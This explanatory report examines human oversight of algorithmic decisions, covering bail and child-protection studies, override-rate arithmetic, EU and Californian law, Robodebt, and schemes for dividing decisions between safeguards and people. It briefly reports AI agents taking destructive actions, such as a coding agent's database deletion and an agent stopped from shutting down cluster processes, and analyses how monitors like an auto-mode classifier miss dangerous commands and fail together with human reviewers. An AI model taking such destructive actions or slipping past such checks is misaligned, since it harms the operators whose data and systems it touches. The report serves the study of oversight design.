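The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience and political affiliations, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, whereas the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

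The estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the best 10% and let only them override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to consider the factors that the better ones use, but they did not test whether this works.

### Why another bail study found the opposite

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in 948 cases, chosen at random, and decided another 943 without it. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following them automatically would have made the decisions worse, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

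One possible reason for the difference is that, as Grimon and Mills note, the trial evaluated only one judge, who may have resembled the best 10% in the other study. Another possible reason is that the two studies compared judges and algorithms differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm at its own threshold, which was stricter than the judge's. In the cases decided without the recommendation, the algorithm would have recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25.2%. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people. An algorithm could therefore rank defendants better than a judge and still recommend bail too often.

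The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released without bail. We can compare two hypothetical policies.

| Result for 100 defendants | Strict policy | Lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| Needless cash bail | 24 | 17 |
| Released, then missed court | 8 | 12 |
| Total harm if both mistakes count equally | 32 | 29 |
| Total harm if a missed court date counts double | 40 | 41 |

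The lenient policy is better if the two mistakes are equally bad, and the strict one is better if a missed court date is more than 1.75 times as bad as needless bail. We cannot determine how bad one mistake is relative to the other by collecting more data about defendants. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), similarly found that the algorithm's recommendations may be too severe unless a community considers misconduct serious enough.

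### A trial that counted injured children

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a risk score, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children in these families had 21% fewer injury-related hospital admissions, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

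Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase, so the teams were not simply following the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had recently changed. The score predicts how much danger a child is in, but the team has to decide whether an investigation would help. A family with a high score might already be getting all the help the agency can offer.

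The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams using the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That estimate depends on their statistical modelling, whereas the 21% figure comes directly from the randomised comparison.

Each of these studies had to define a better decision, and each definition leaves something out.

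| Study | What counts as a better decision | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Agreement with the score the tool should have shown | Whether the child was really in danger |
| Angelova and colleagues | Fewer missed court dates and arrests at the same release rate | Harm to people in jail, and whether the release rate is right |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Bail only for people who would otherwise miss court or offend | Which of the two mistakes is worse |
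| Grimon and Mills | Fewer hospital admissions linked to maltreatment | Harm that never leads to a hospital visit |

De-Arteaga and colleagues partly filled the gap by looking at what happened after investigations. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score was lower than it should have been, but to only 15% of the other investigated families. This suggests that the workers had noticed real problems, although the same agency also judged which families to offer services to.

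The evidence against discretion is strongest where the law has already settled the conflict of values. Angelova and colleagues could call a judge inaccurate because the law required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Defenders of discretion therefore cannot appeal to values to excuse most of those overrides. The study is weaker evidence about decisions whose purpose is still in dispute, and Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once. More research may not settle the question soon. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes two earlier reviews that both reported a lack of good studies.

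### Testing whether a person could have decided otherwise

All four arguments for discretion assume that the person can really reach a different decision. An organisation can check part of this by inspecting, for example, whether the reviewer has the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require. But a reviewer with both may still follow the machine every time, so the organisation also has to test what she does.

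*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, examines whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. This approach, which changes the recommendation but not the case, suits decisions about values because it doesn't require agreement on the right answer. A second experiment keeps the recommendation the same and changes a fact that ought to matter, such as whether a tenant with unpaid rent was in a coma.

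| What changes the reviewer's decision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the recommendation | She is passing on the machine's decision |
| Only the facts | She is deciding for herself and ignoring the machine |
| Both | She is weighing the recommendation against the facts |
| Neither | She is deciding by habit |

The Dane County trial came close to the first experiment. The judge disagreed with the algorithm in 30.1% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 24.5% after seeing it, so the recommendation had a fairly small influence. The software fault in Allegheny County accidentally created something like the second experiment. Workers who saw similar scores investigated about twice as many families when the facts suggested greater danger. People in both places could evidently decide differently from the machine. The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues could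 too, but most of them made things worse by doing so.

Many organisations look only at the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *g* the share of right ones that she rejects. Her override rate is

*o* = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*g*

The share of errors the reviewer corrects, *c*, therefore can't exceed her override rate divided by the machine's error rate, *o*/*w*. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and she rejects 0.5% of all recommendations, she corrects at most one error in 20. If only 0.5% are wrong, she could be rejecting every error and nothing else. An override rate near zero is therefore alarming only if the machine's error rate is much higher.

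The rate is even harder to interpret in small samples. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who catches every error has about a 61% chance of finding nothing to reject in 100 cases. Over 1,000 cases that chance falls below 1%, so having no overrides would be strong evidence that a reviewer was missing errors.

A higher override rate is not necessarily reassuring, because people may reject accurate recommendations and accept inaccurate ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A low rate may also reflect the effort of overriding more than the reviewer's opinion of the machine.

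People who disagree about values may not agree on *w*, so the formula cannot show whether a low override rate is a problem. A benefits office could still test its reviewers with invented files, which would affect no real claimants. It could give half the reviewers a file with a recommendation to pay and the other half the same file with a recommendation to refuse. If nearly everyone in both groups agreed with the recommendation they saw, the machine would be making the decisions.

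## Legal duties of oversight and responsibility for harm

A benefits officer who agrees with every automated recommendation would satisfy a law that required only a human signature. Newer laws therefore specify what the reviewer must be able to do, or limit how far an organisation may rely on the system. They also affect who is held responsible when the system and the reviewer are both wrong.

### Article 14, clause by clause

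The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess benefit claims. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, so a coding agent that manages a car rental database, like the one at PocketOS, would probably not qualify.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the oversight rule. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation using it), or both. Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must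 be able to do.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | The anomaly appears in a log that nobody reads |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows about the bias and still defers to the machine |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She sees a risk score but not what it predicts |
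| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The output has already caused an irreversible action |
| 4(e) | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The system has no safe state halfway through a task |

Clause 4(e) requires more than a stop button, because stopping a payroll run halfway does not leave it in a safe state. Clause 4(b) is easier to meet than it seems, since a provider can make someone aware of automation bias with a warning that does nothing to reduce it.

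Deployers have a matching duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs, but neither addresses conflicting incentives, such as output targets that penalise careful checking, or sets a maximum miss rate. A court might read "effectively" in paragraph 1 as a standard of performance, but it would have to choose that limit itself.

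Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. These people may work for the same organisation, and one may operate the system. Mishcon de Reya quotes the Act's explanation that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified.

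If two checkers each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But if one false match in ten shows a lookalike who fools everybody, both will confirm about 11%, even though each checker's overall error rate is still 20%. National or EU law can also waive the second check if it considers the requirement disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone's detention.

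None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, benefits and biometric identification. The date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. The deadline for certain systems used by public authorities is 2 August 2030, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

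### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

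Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had long been a concern. If any human involvement were enough to avoid the rule, a bank could pay someone to sign whatever the computer produced.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency gave only an outline and maintained that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

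The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments behind this. The first is that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The second is that a narrower reading would have left a gap in people's right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the lender could not have explained a formula it did not have, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

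Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* emphasises that human involvement at the banks did not change the result. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. According to Michalsons, the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether an exemption in German law covered the scoring.

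The court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". A lender whose staff approve one in 100 applicants with poor scores almost certainly draws strongly on the score, while one whose staff approve 40 in 100 probably does not. The test also measures the score's influence rather than the quality of the review, so staff who examine every file and agree with a very accurate score would produce the same refusal rate as staff who read nothing. A lender worried about the ruling could tell staff to reverse some refusals at random, which would weaken the link to the score without improving the decisions overall.

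### California's rule on firing

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies from 1 July 2027. The act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law does not define "primarily" and predicts litigation over it.

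The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) bars the employer from using the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A doubtful output is therefore blocked by default, which favours the employee, whereas an overseer under Article 14 has to intervene to stop a bad output. Blocking the output also does little harm, since the employee keeps her job while the employer looks for better evidence.

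The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner fails for two hours, and software recommends firing her for being idle. A manager who checks the scanner log will see two idle hours and may conclude that the software was right. Interviewing her colleagues would reveal the fault. The law accepts such interviews as corroboration but does not require them.

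Employers who rely primarily on such a system must tell the employee so in writing and name someone she can contact. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. In a dispute over human review, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes a manager three hours at $60 an hour, it costs $180, so the penalty alone would make the review financially worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught exceeded 36%. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which strengthens the incentive to carry out reviews.

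The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The new law therefore does not protect a contract delivery driver when an app cuts off her work.

### Decisions on lethal force

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A ship's captain might exercise that judgement once, by switching on a missile defence system in a particular place during an attack. The system would then select incoming missiles faster than any crew could. Of the four jobs a person can do, the captain's is to set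 the rules rather than approve each action.

The directive also requires realistic testing. For many types of autonomous weapon, senior officials must approve the project before development begins and again before the armed forces use the weapon. People therefore exercise much of their control well before any battle, when they have time to examine evidence.

The rule for nuclear weapons is stricter, but it exists only as a political statement. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use these weapons, but they created no inspections or penalties. The statement covers the decision to launch but not the warning systems that inform it, so a leader with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm would still count as being in control.

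Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. The latest conference under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for a month earlier. The Committee wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and restrictions on all others.

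In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists also blamed the United States, and that seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

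### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do. The promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so a government can adopt it without showing that it works. If the algorithm fails, blame shifts from the officials who chose it to the employees who were supposed to correct it.

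Whether oversight rules do harm in this way depends on what a government would do without them. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses 5% of valid benefit claims and reviewers correct a fifth of those errors, which leaves 4%. If the government would have used the algorithm anyway, the rule has reduced the error rate from 5% to 4%. If the government would otherwise have kept caseworkers who wrongly refuse 3%, the rule has raised the rate from 3% to 4%, because legislators accepted the algorithm because they expected human review to correct more of its errors. Green's objection is strongest for controversial systems that would not have been approved without a promise of human review.

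He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The obvious drawback is delay. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of 100,000 valid claims a year and an algorithm would wrongly refuse 3%, each year of waiting means 2,000 more wrong refusals. Agencies rarely have to prove that their existing staff do well either. A small randomised trial would reduce both problems because it measures the old and new methods at the same time, as Grimon and Mills did with child-protection teams.

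### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, responsibility can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where confusing instruments and gaps in training contributed to the operators' mistakes.

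Article 14 of the EU AI Act could lead to more human overseers being blamed for harm they had little power to prevent. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter. A company could then show that the overseer had training, a warning about automation bias and a stop control, without mentioning that she had only four seconds to review each case.

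AI agents make it more tempting to blame an individual, because many organisations contribute to a failure. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS and the suppliers of the model, the coding agent and the data hosting all played a part. If an employee had clicked "yes" to the deletion, blaming her would have been much simpler than dividing responsibility among four companies.

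Defenders of named reviewers reply that without a named reviewer, nobody is held responsible, because each organisation can blame another and the person harmed has nobody to question. They add that someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to check it and refuse when necessary.

The threat of blame is a good reason to hold somebody responsible, but this does not justify choosing the nearest person. Blame improves safety only if the person blamed can change something, such as the number of cases per hour or the decision to use the system. California's law penalises the employer, not the manager who corroborated the firing. Courts can also make a company pay for a defective product without identifying a careless employee, although the victim may then be compensated without learning who decided what.

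### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$500 in each of those fortnights. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, it would claim A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, although she owed nothing.

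Staff had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, partly by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In a later class action, the court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded the money it had collected. A royal commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

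A law about AI might not have covered Robodebt. The EU Act defines AI systems as those that infer how to produce their outputs, and Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 involved no inference. Article 22 of the GDPR would fit better because it applies to automated processing of any kind. But a reviewer who looked only at the averaged income would still have confirmed a student's incorrect debt. Catching the error would have required payslips. At half an hour a case, checking 20,000 cases a week would have taken about 270 full-time staff, and the scheme saved money largely by avoiding that work.

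Elish's account fits Robodebt only in part. Some frontline employees noticed the errors and warned their superiors but had no power to stop the scheme. The royal commission, which reported in 2023, mainly criticised ministers and senior officials, so these employees did not become scapegoats. The recipients bore the harm instead. They had even less control over the system than its operators, and had to correct its mistakes or pay for them.

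The case also weakens the argument that naming a responsible person ensures accountability. Ministers and heads of department were formally responsible throughout, and government lawyers had doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had together broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left. Still, records of who had approved what allowed investigators to trace the failure to particular people, which would have been much harder if only "the system" had been responsible.

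Green's proposal would have worked best in this case. The department could have taken 1,000 old cases with known fortnightly earnings, applied the averaging to them and counted the false debts. Irregular work is common among people who receive benefits, so the fault would have appeared quickly. But a requirement for evidence would have achieved little unless the department also had to publish the result for outsiders to examine. The royal commission found that officials' proposal had misled the Cabinet about whether the scheme needed new legislation.

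## Dividing decisions between safeguards and people

Robodebt automated two decisions. Software was well suited to the first, finding people whose tax and benefit records did not match, but it lacked the payslips needed for the second, deciding whether those people owed money. Organisations can avoid this mistake by choosing separately, for each kind of decision, whether an engineered safeguard, a person or both should have the final say. Five questions can help them choose.

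### Five questions

1. *Can anyone undo the harm?* If a tested restore exists, an agent can act first and people can review the results afterwards. Otherwise, a guardrail or a person has to check the action before it runs. Nobody can unsend a birthday e-mail to a customer, but it does no harm, so it needs no check.
2. *How fast must someone decide?* What matters is the time available compared with the time a competent person needs. If an intruder is copying files and an engineer would need 20 minutes to confirm it, software has to cut the connection or the company will lose the files.
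3. *How often does the decision arise?* People tire of frequent decisions, and thousands of past cases let engineers measure how often a rule fails. A decision that arises twice a year can have an hour of somebody's full attention, though she will have had little practice at it.
4. *Can someone write the rule beforehand?* Prohibitions are often easier to write than permissions. A hospital can forbid its software to exceed a drug's maximum dose long before it can specify the right dose for every patient.
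5. *Do reasonable people disagree about the goal?* If they do, better predictions will not settle the matter. Someone with the authority to choose must do so, either case by case or once in a published rule.

The answers sometimes conflict. Shooting down an incoming missile is irreversible, which favours a check beforehand, but a person may not have time to make one. Software can make the final decision in such cases only if it measures the danger reliably and its false alarms do little harm. Otherwise, the organisation has to change the action, for example by adding a delay, or not automate it.

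### How published schemes sort decisions

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) contains the closest published scheme, which sorts software security tasks by five criteria. Three overlap with the questions above: whether someone can undo the action, how much time there is, and whether there is a check independent of the acting model. The other two are the severity of the harm and whether an attacker can influence what the software reads. The attacker criterion fills a gap, because a rule that works against honest mistakes may fail against someone trying to get around it.

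Under this scheme, software may act unsupervised only if it can undo the action quickly, the harm would be small, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence. Removing duplicate security alerts is one example. A person must approve an action if there is time for an informed review and the harm would be severe or hard to undo. For many actions in between, software acts within limits set by an accountable person, while a supervisor watches and can stop it.

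The scheme is less clear about urgent, irreversible actions. Ghanem's assignment rule would let software take such an action without approval if an independent check could verify it, but Ghanem describes that level of autonomy as covering only reversible actions with limited consequences.

Ghanem always sends changes to the software's goals to a person, but does not use disagreement as a criterion. That suits a company that can choose its own goals, but is less helpful to a benefits office whose goals are in dispute. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) come closer in *Intelligent AI Delegation* by including subjectivity in their list of eleven task characteristics. They would usually have a person specify the values for highly subjective tasks. Their example is designing a logo, where the client's taste decides the outcome. In a dispute over benefits, the family, the taxpayer and the agency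 may want different things, so asking one of them is not enough.

Simpler schemes depend mainly on whether an action can be reversed. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the technology company Infineo, gives his rule as "what can be unwound versus what can't". *CASEL* (2026) divides an agent's actions into reading, reversible, compensable and irreversible, and provides for human approval of the last two. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also considers how much damage an action could do. It applies prohibitions first, then standing permissions, and sends whatever remains to a person, so a broad permission can never override a prohibition.

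*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) warns against confusing reversibility with approval. Reversibility depends on the action and the resources needed to undo it, so a manager's approval doesn't make a deletion easier to reverse. Whether a person must approve an action is a design choice.

Reversibility can also depend on what the agent did earlier. A web request is usually harmless, but if the agent has just read private data, the request could leak it. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that treats any action that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. In 29 recorded runs where an attack had succeeded, the guard would have referred the harmful action to a person every time, while a rule that only separated reading from writing would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases depend on counting web look-ups as possible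 leaks, so the result is weak evidence about attacks in general.

### What a second check adds

When a decision calls for both software and a person, the organisation needs to know how much the second check will catch. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Adding their review would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people's errors had been independent of auto mode's, the share would have risen to 90.5%.

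The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% overall, probably because some dangerous commands look harmless to everyone. Suppose 80% of the dangerous commands look dangerous and 20% look harmless. Auto mode stops 99% of the dangerous-looking ones and 49% of the harmless-looking ones, while the testers refuse 16% and 4%. These invented figures reproduce the overall rates of 89% for auto mode and 13.6% for the testers. But most of the commands that auto mode misses look harmless, so the testers catch only about 5% of them. The two checks tend to miss the same commands because those commands are hard for both. Ghanem traces this effect to a 1985 model of software faults by Eckhardt and Lee.

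Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure how far a program that writes code and one that checks it fail together. The same arithmetic works for two checks, *A* and *B*:

ρ = P(both miss) / [P(*A* misses) × P(*B* misses)]

A ρ of 1 means that the checks fail independently. Here ρ is about 1.10, but it could not have exceeded 1.16 even if the testers had caught nothing that auto mode missed, because they missed 86% of all the commands. A ratio near 1 is therefore no evidence that a weak check is worth adding.

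Each of the six extra catches would also take about 240 hours of people's time if one command in 1,000 were dangerous and each prompt took five seconds to answer. At that rate, people would have to answer about a million prompts to encounter 1,053 dangerous ones.

These results are weak evidence about a rested expert who sees only escalated cases. The testers answered every prompt and worked in code that was not theirs. An expert with 20 difficult cases a day could investigate each one, and would see dangerous cases often enough to expect them. Turan's simulation also suggests that she would do better with fewer requests, though only because it assumes that reviewers tire. However, she could not catch the dangerous commands that auto mode wrongly rates as safe, because the classifier would not escalate them. It would have to escalate doubtful commands as well as clearly dangerous ones.

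The table compares the experiment with two hypothetical arrangements. In both, the classifier flags half of the 116 missed commands as doubtful, and an expert refuses 80% of those.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Auto mode alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Auto mode and the testers | 943 (89.6%) |
| The same, if their errors were independent | About 953 (90.5%) |
| Auto mode and an expert who can only refuse | About 983 (93.4%) |
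| Auto mode and an expert who also reviews blocked commands and wrongly releases 10% | About 890 (84.5%) |

Adding a veto can only increase the number of dangerous commands stopped, while letting someone lift blocks can reduce it. Companies still need someone to lift mistaken blocks so that legitimate work can continue, but they can require stronger evidence for releasing a blocked command than for refusing a doubtful one.

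### When people and AI do better together

Research on ordinary tasks also suggests that adding a person can make results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

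People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

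In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore apply best to people who can overrule a machine in either direction, like the expert who can release blocked commands, and less well to people who can only refuse what the machine would allow. Most of the experiments also measured average performance, whereas a final safeguard is meant to stop rare disasters.

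Later work supports the main finding but qualifies it. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI. Across the 171 results that included AI working alone, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI did separate parts of the task, although the analysis cannot show that the division was the cause. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022–23 alone.

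People may also do badly because they never learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the original 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. When people saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they may have done better (*g* = 0.30), but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback.

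Feedback is hard to give on the decisions that most need human judgement. If an engineer refuses to approve a deletion, nobody may learn whether it would have done harm. Companies can partly solve this by testing engineers on past incidents whose outcomes are known.

### Four decisions worked through

The five questions give different answers for four decisions that software could make or recommend.

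| Question | Restart a server | Delete a customer database | End a family's benefits | Authorise a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Usually, within minutes | Only from a separate copy | The lost income, but not an eviction | No |
| How fast must someone decide? | Within minutes | Within days | Within weeks | Within seconds or days |
| How often does it arise? | Daily | A few times a year | Thousands of times a year | Rarely, except in war |
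| Can someone write the rule beforehand? | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Only prohibitions |
| Do people disagree about the goal? | Hardly ever | Seldom | Often | Often |

Software can make the final decision on restarting a web server. Suppose a service has ten servers and needs seven. A guardrail lets an agent restart a server only after three failed health checks, and never more than two servers at once. If a server does not recover, a rollback restores its last working settings while the others handle its traffic. Engineers set these limits, read the log each week and take over after two failed restarts. The limit on simultaneous restarts matters because a routine action can be disastrous on a large scale. Anthropic reports that auto mode once stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster.

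The remaining weakness is that the same command can be far more dangerous on one machine than on another. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lists restarting a safety-critical industrial process among the actions that should wait for human approval. To apply that rule, a company needs an accurate list of the servers that control physical equipment. Ghanem similarly allows software to disconnect a live server from the network on its own only if someone has tested automatic restoration.

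Deleting a customer database is rarely urgent, so an agent doesn't need to do it alone. The storage service can act as the guardrail by rejecting deletion commands sent with any agent's token. For rollback, it hides the database for seven days before erasing it, since a 48-hour delay could run out over a weekend. The company also keeps a copy under an account that no agent can reach. An engineer approves the deletion on a screen that shows how many customers used the database that week and when someone last tested the backup. She gets so few of these requests that she can spend ten minutes on each.

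She could still approve the wrong database if two have similar names. An agent could also empty a database without deleting its storage volume. The seven-day delay would not help there, so the separate copy has to cover that case.

Ending a family's benefits can cause irreversible harm, because the agency can repay the money but cannot return a home the family has lost in the meantime. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores automated systems partly on how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed, and the score determines which protections an agency must provide. Earlier wording in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described decisions with little or no impact as "reversible and brief", which could fit a two-month gap in payments even if the family lost its home. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide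 on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, agencies cannot avoid the rules by having an officer make the final decision.

A one-sided guardrail suits this case. The software can continue a family's payments, but only a caseworker can end them, so the family is paid until she decides. If she ends them by mistake, the rollback is back payment, an emergency grant and the cancellation of any debt notice. She needs the authority to disagree with the software and enough time to phone the family.

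Legislators have to decide how much this protection is worth. Suppose software flags 2,000 families in a month, 1,900 of them correctly, and each receives $800 a month. Continuing every payment for a month while caseworkers check would cost $1.52 million in benefits that the agency did not owe, or $15,200 for each of the 100 families wrongly flagged. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is too much. Even with this protection, caseworkers may follow the software when it is wrong. If they end benefits for half of those 100 families, and only a third of these appeal, about 33 families will lose money they were entitled to and never get it back.

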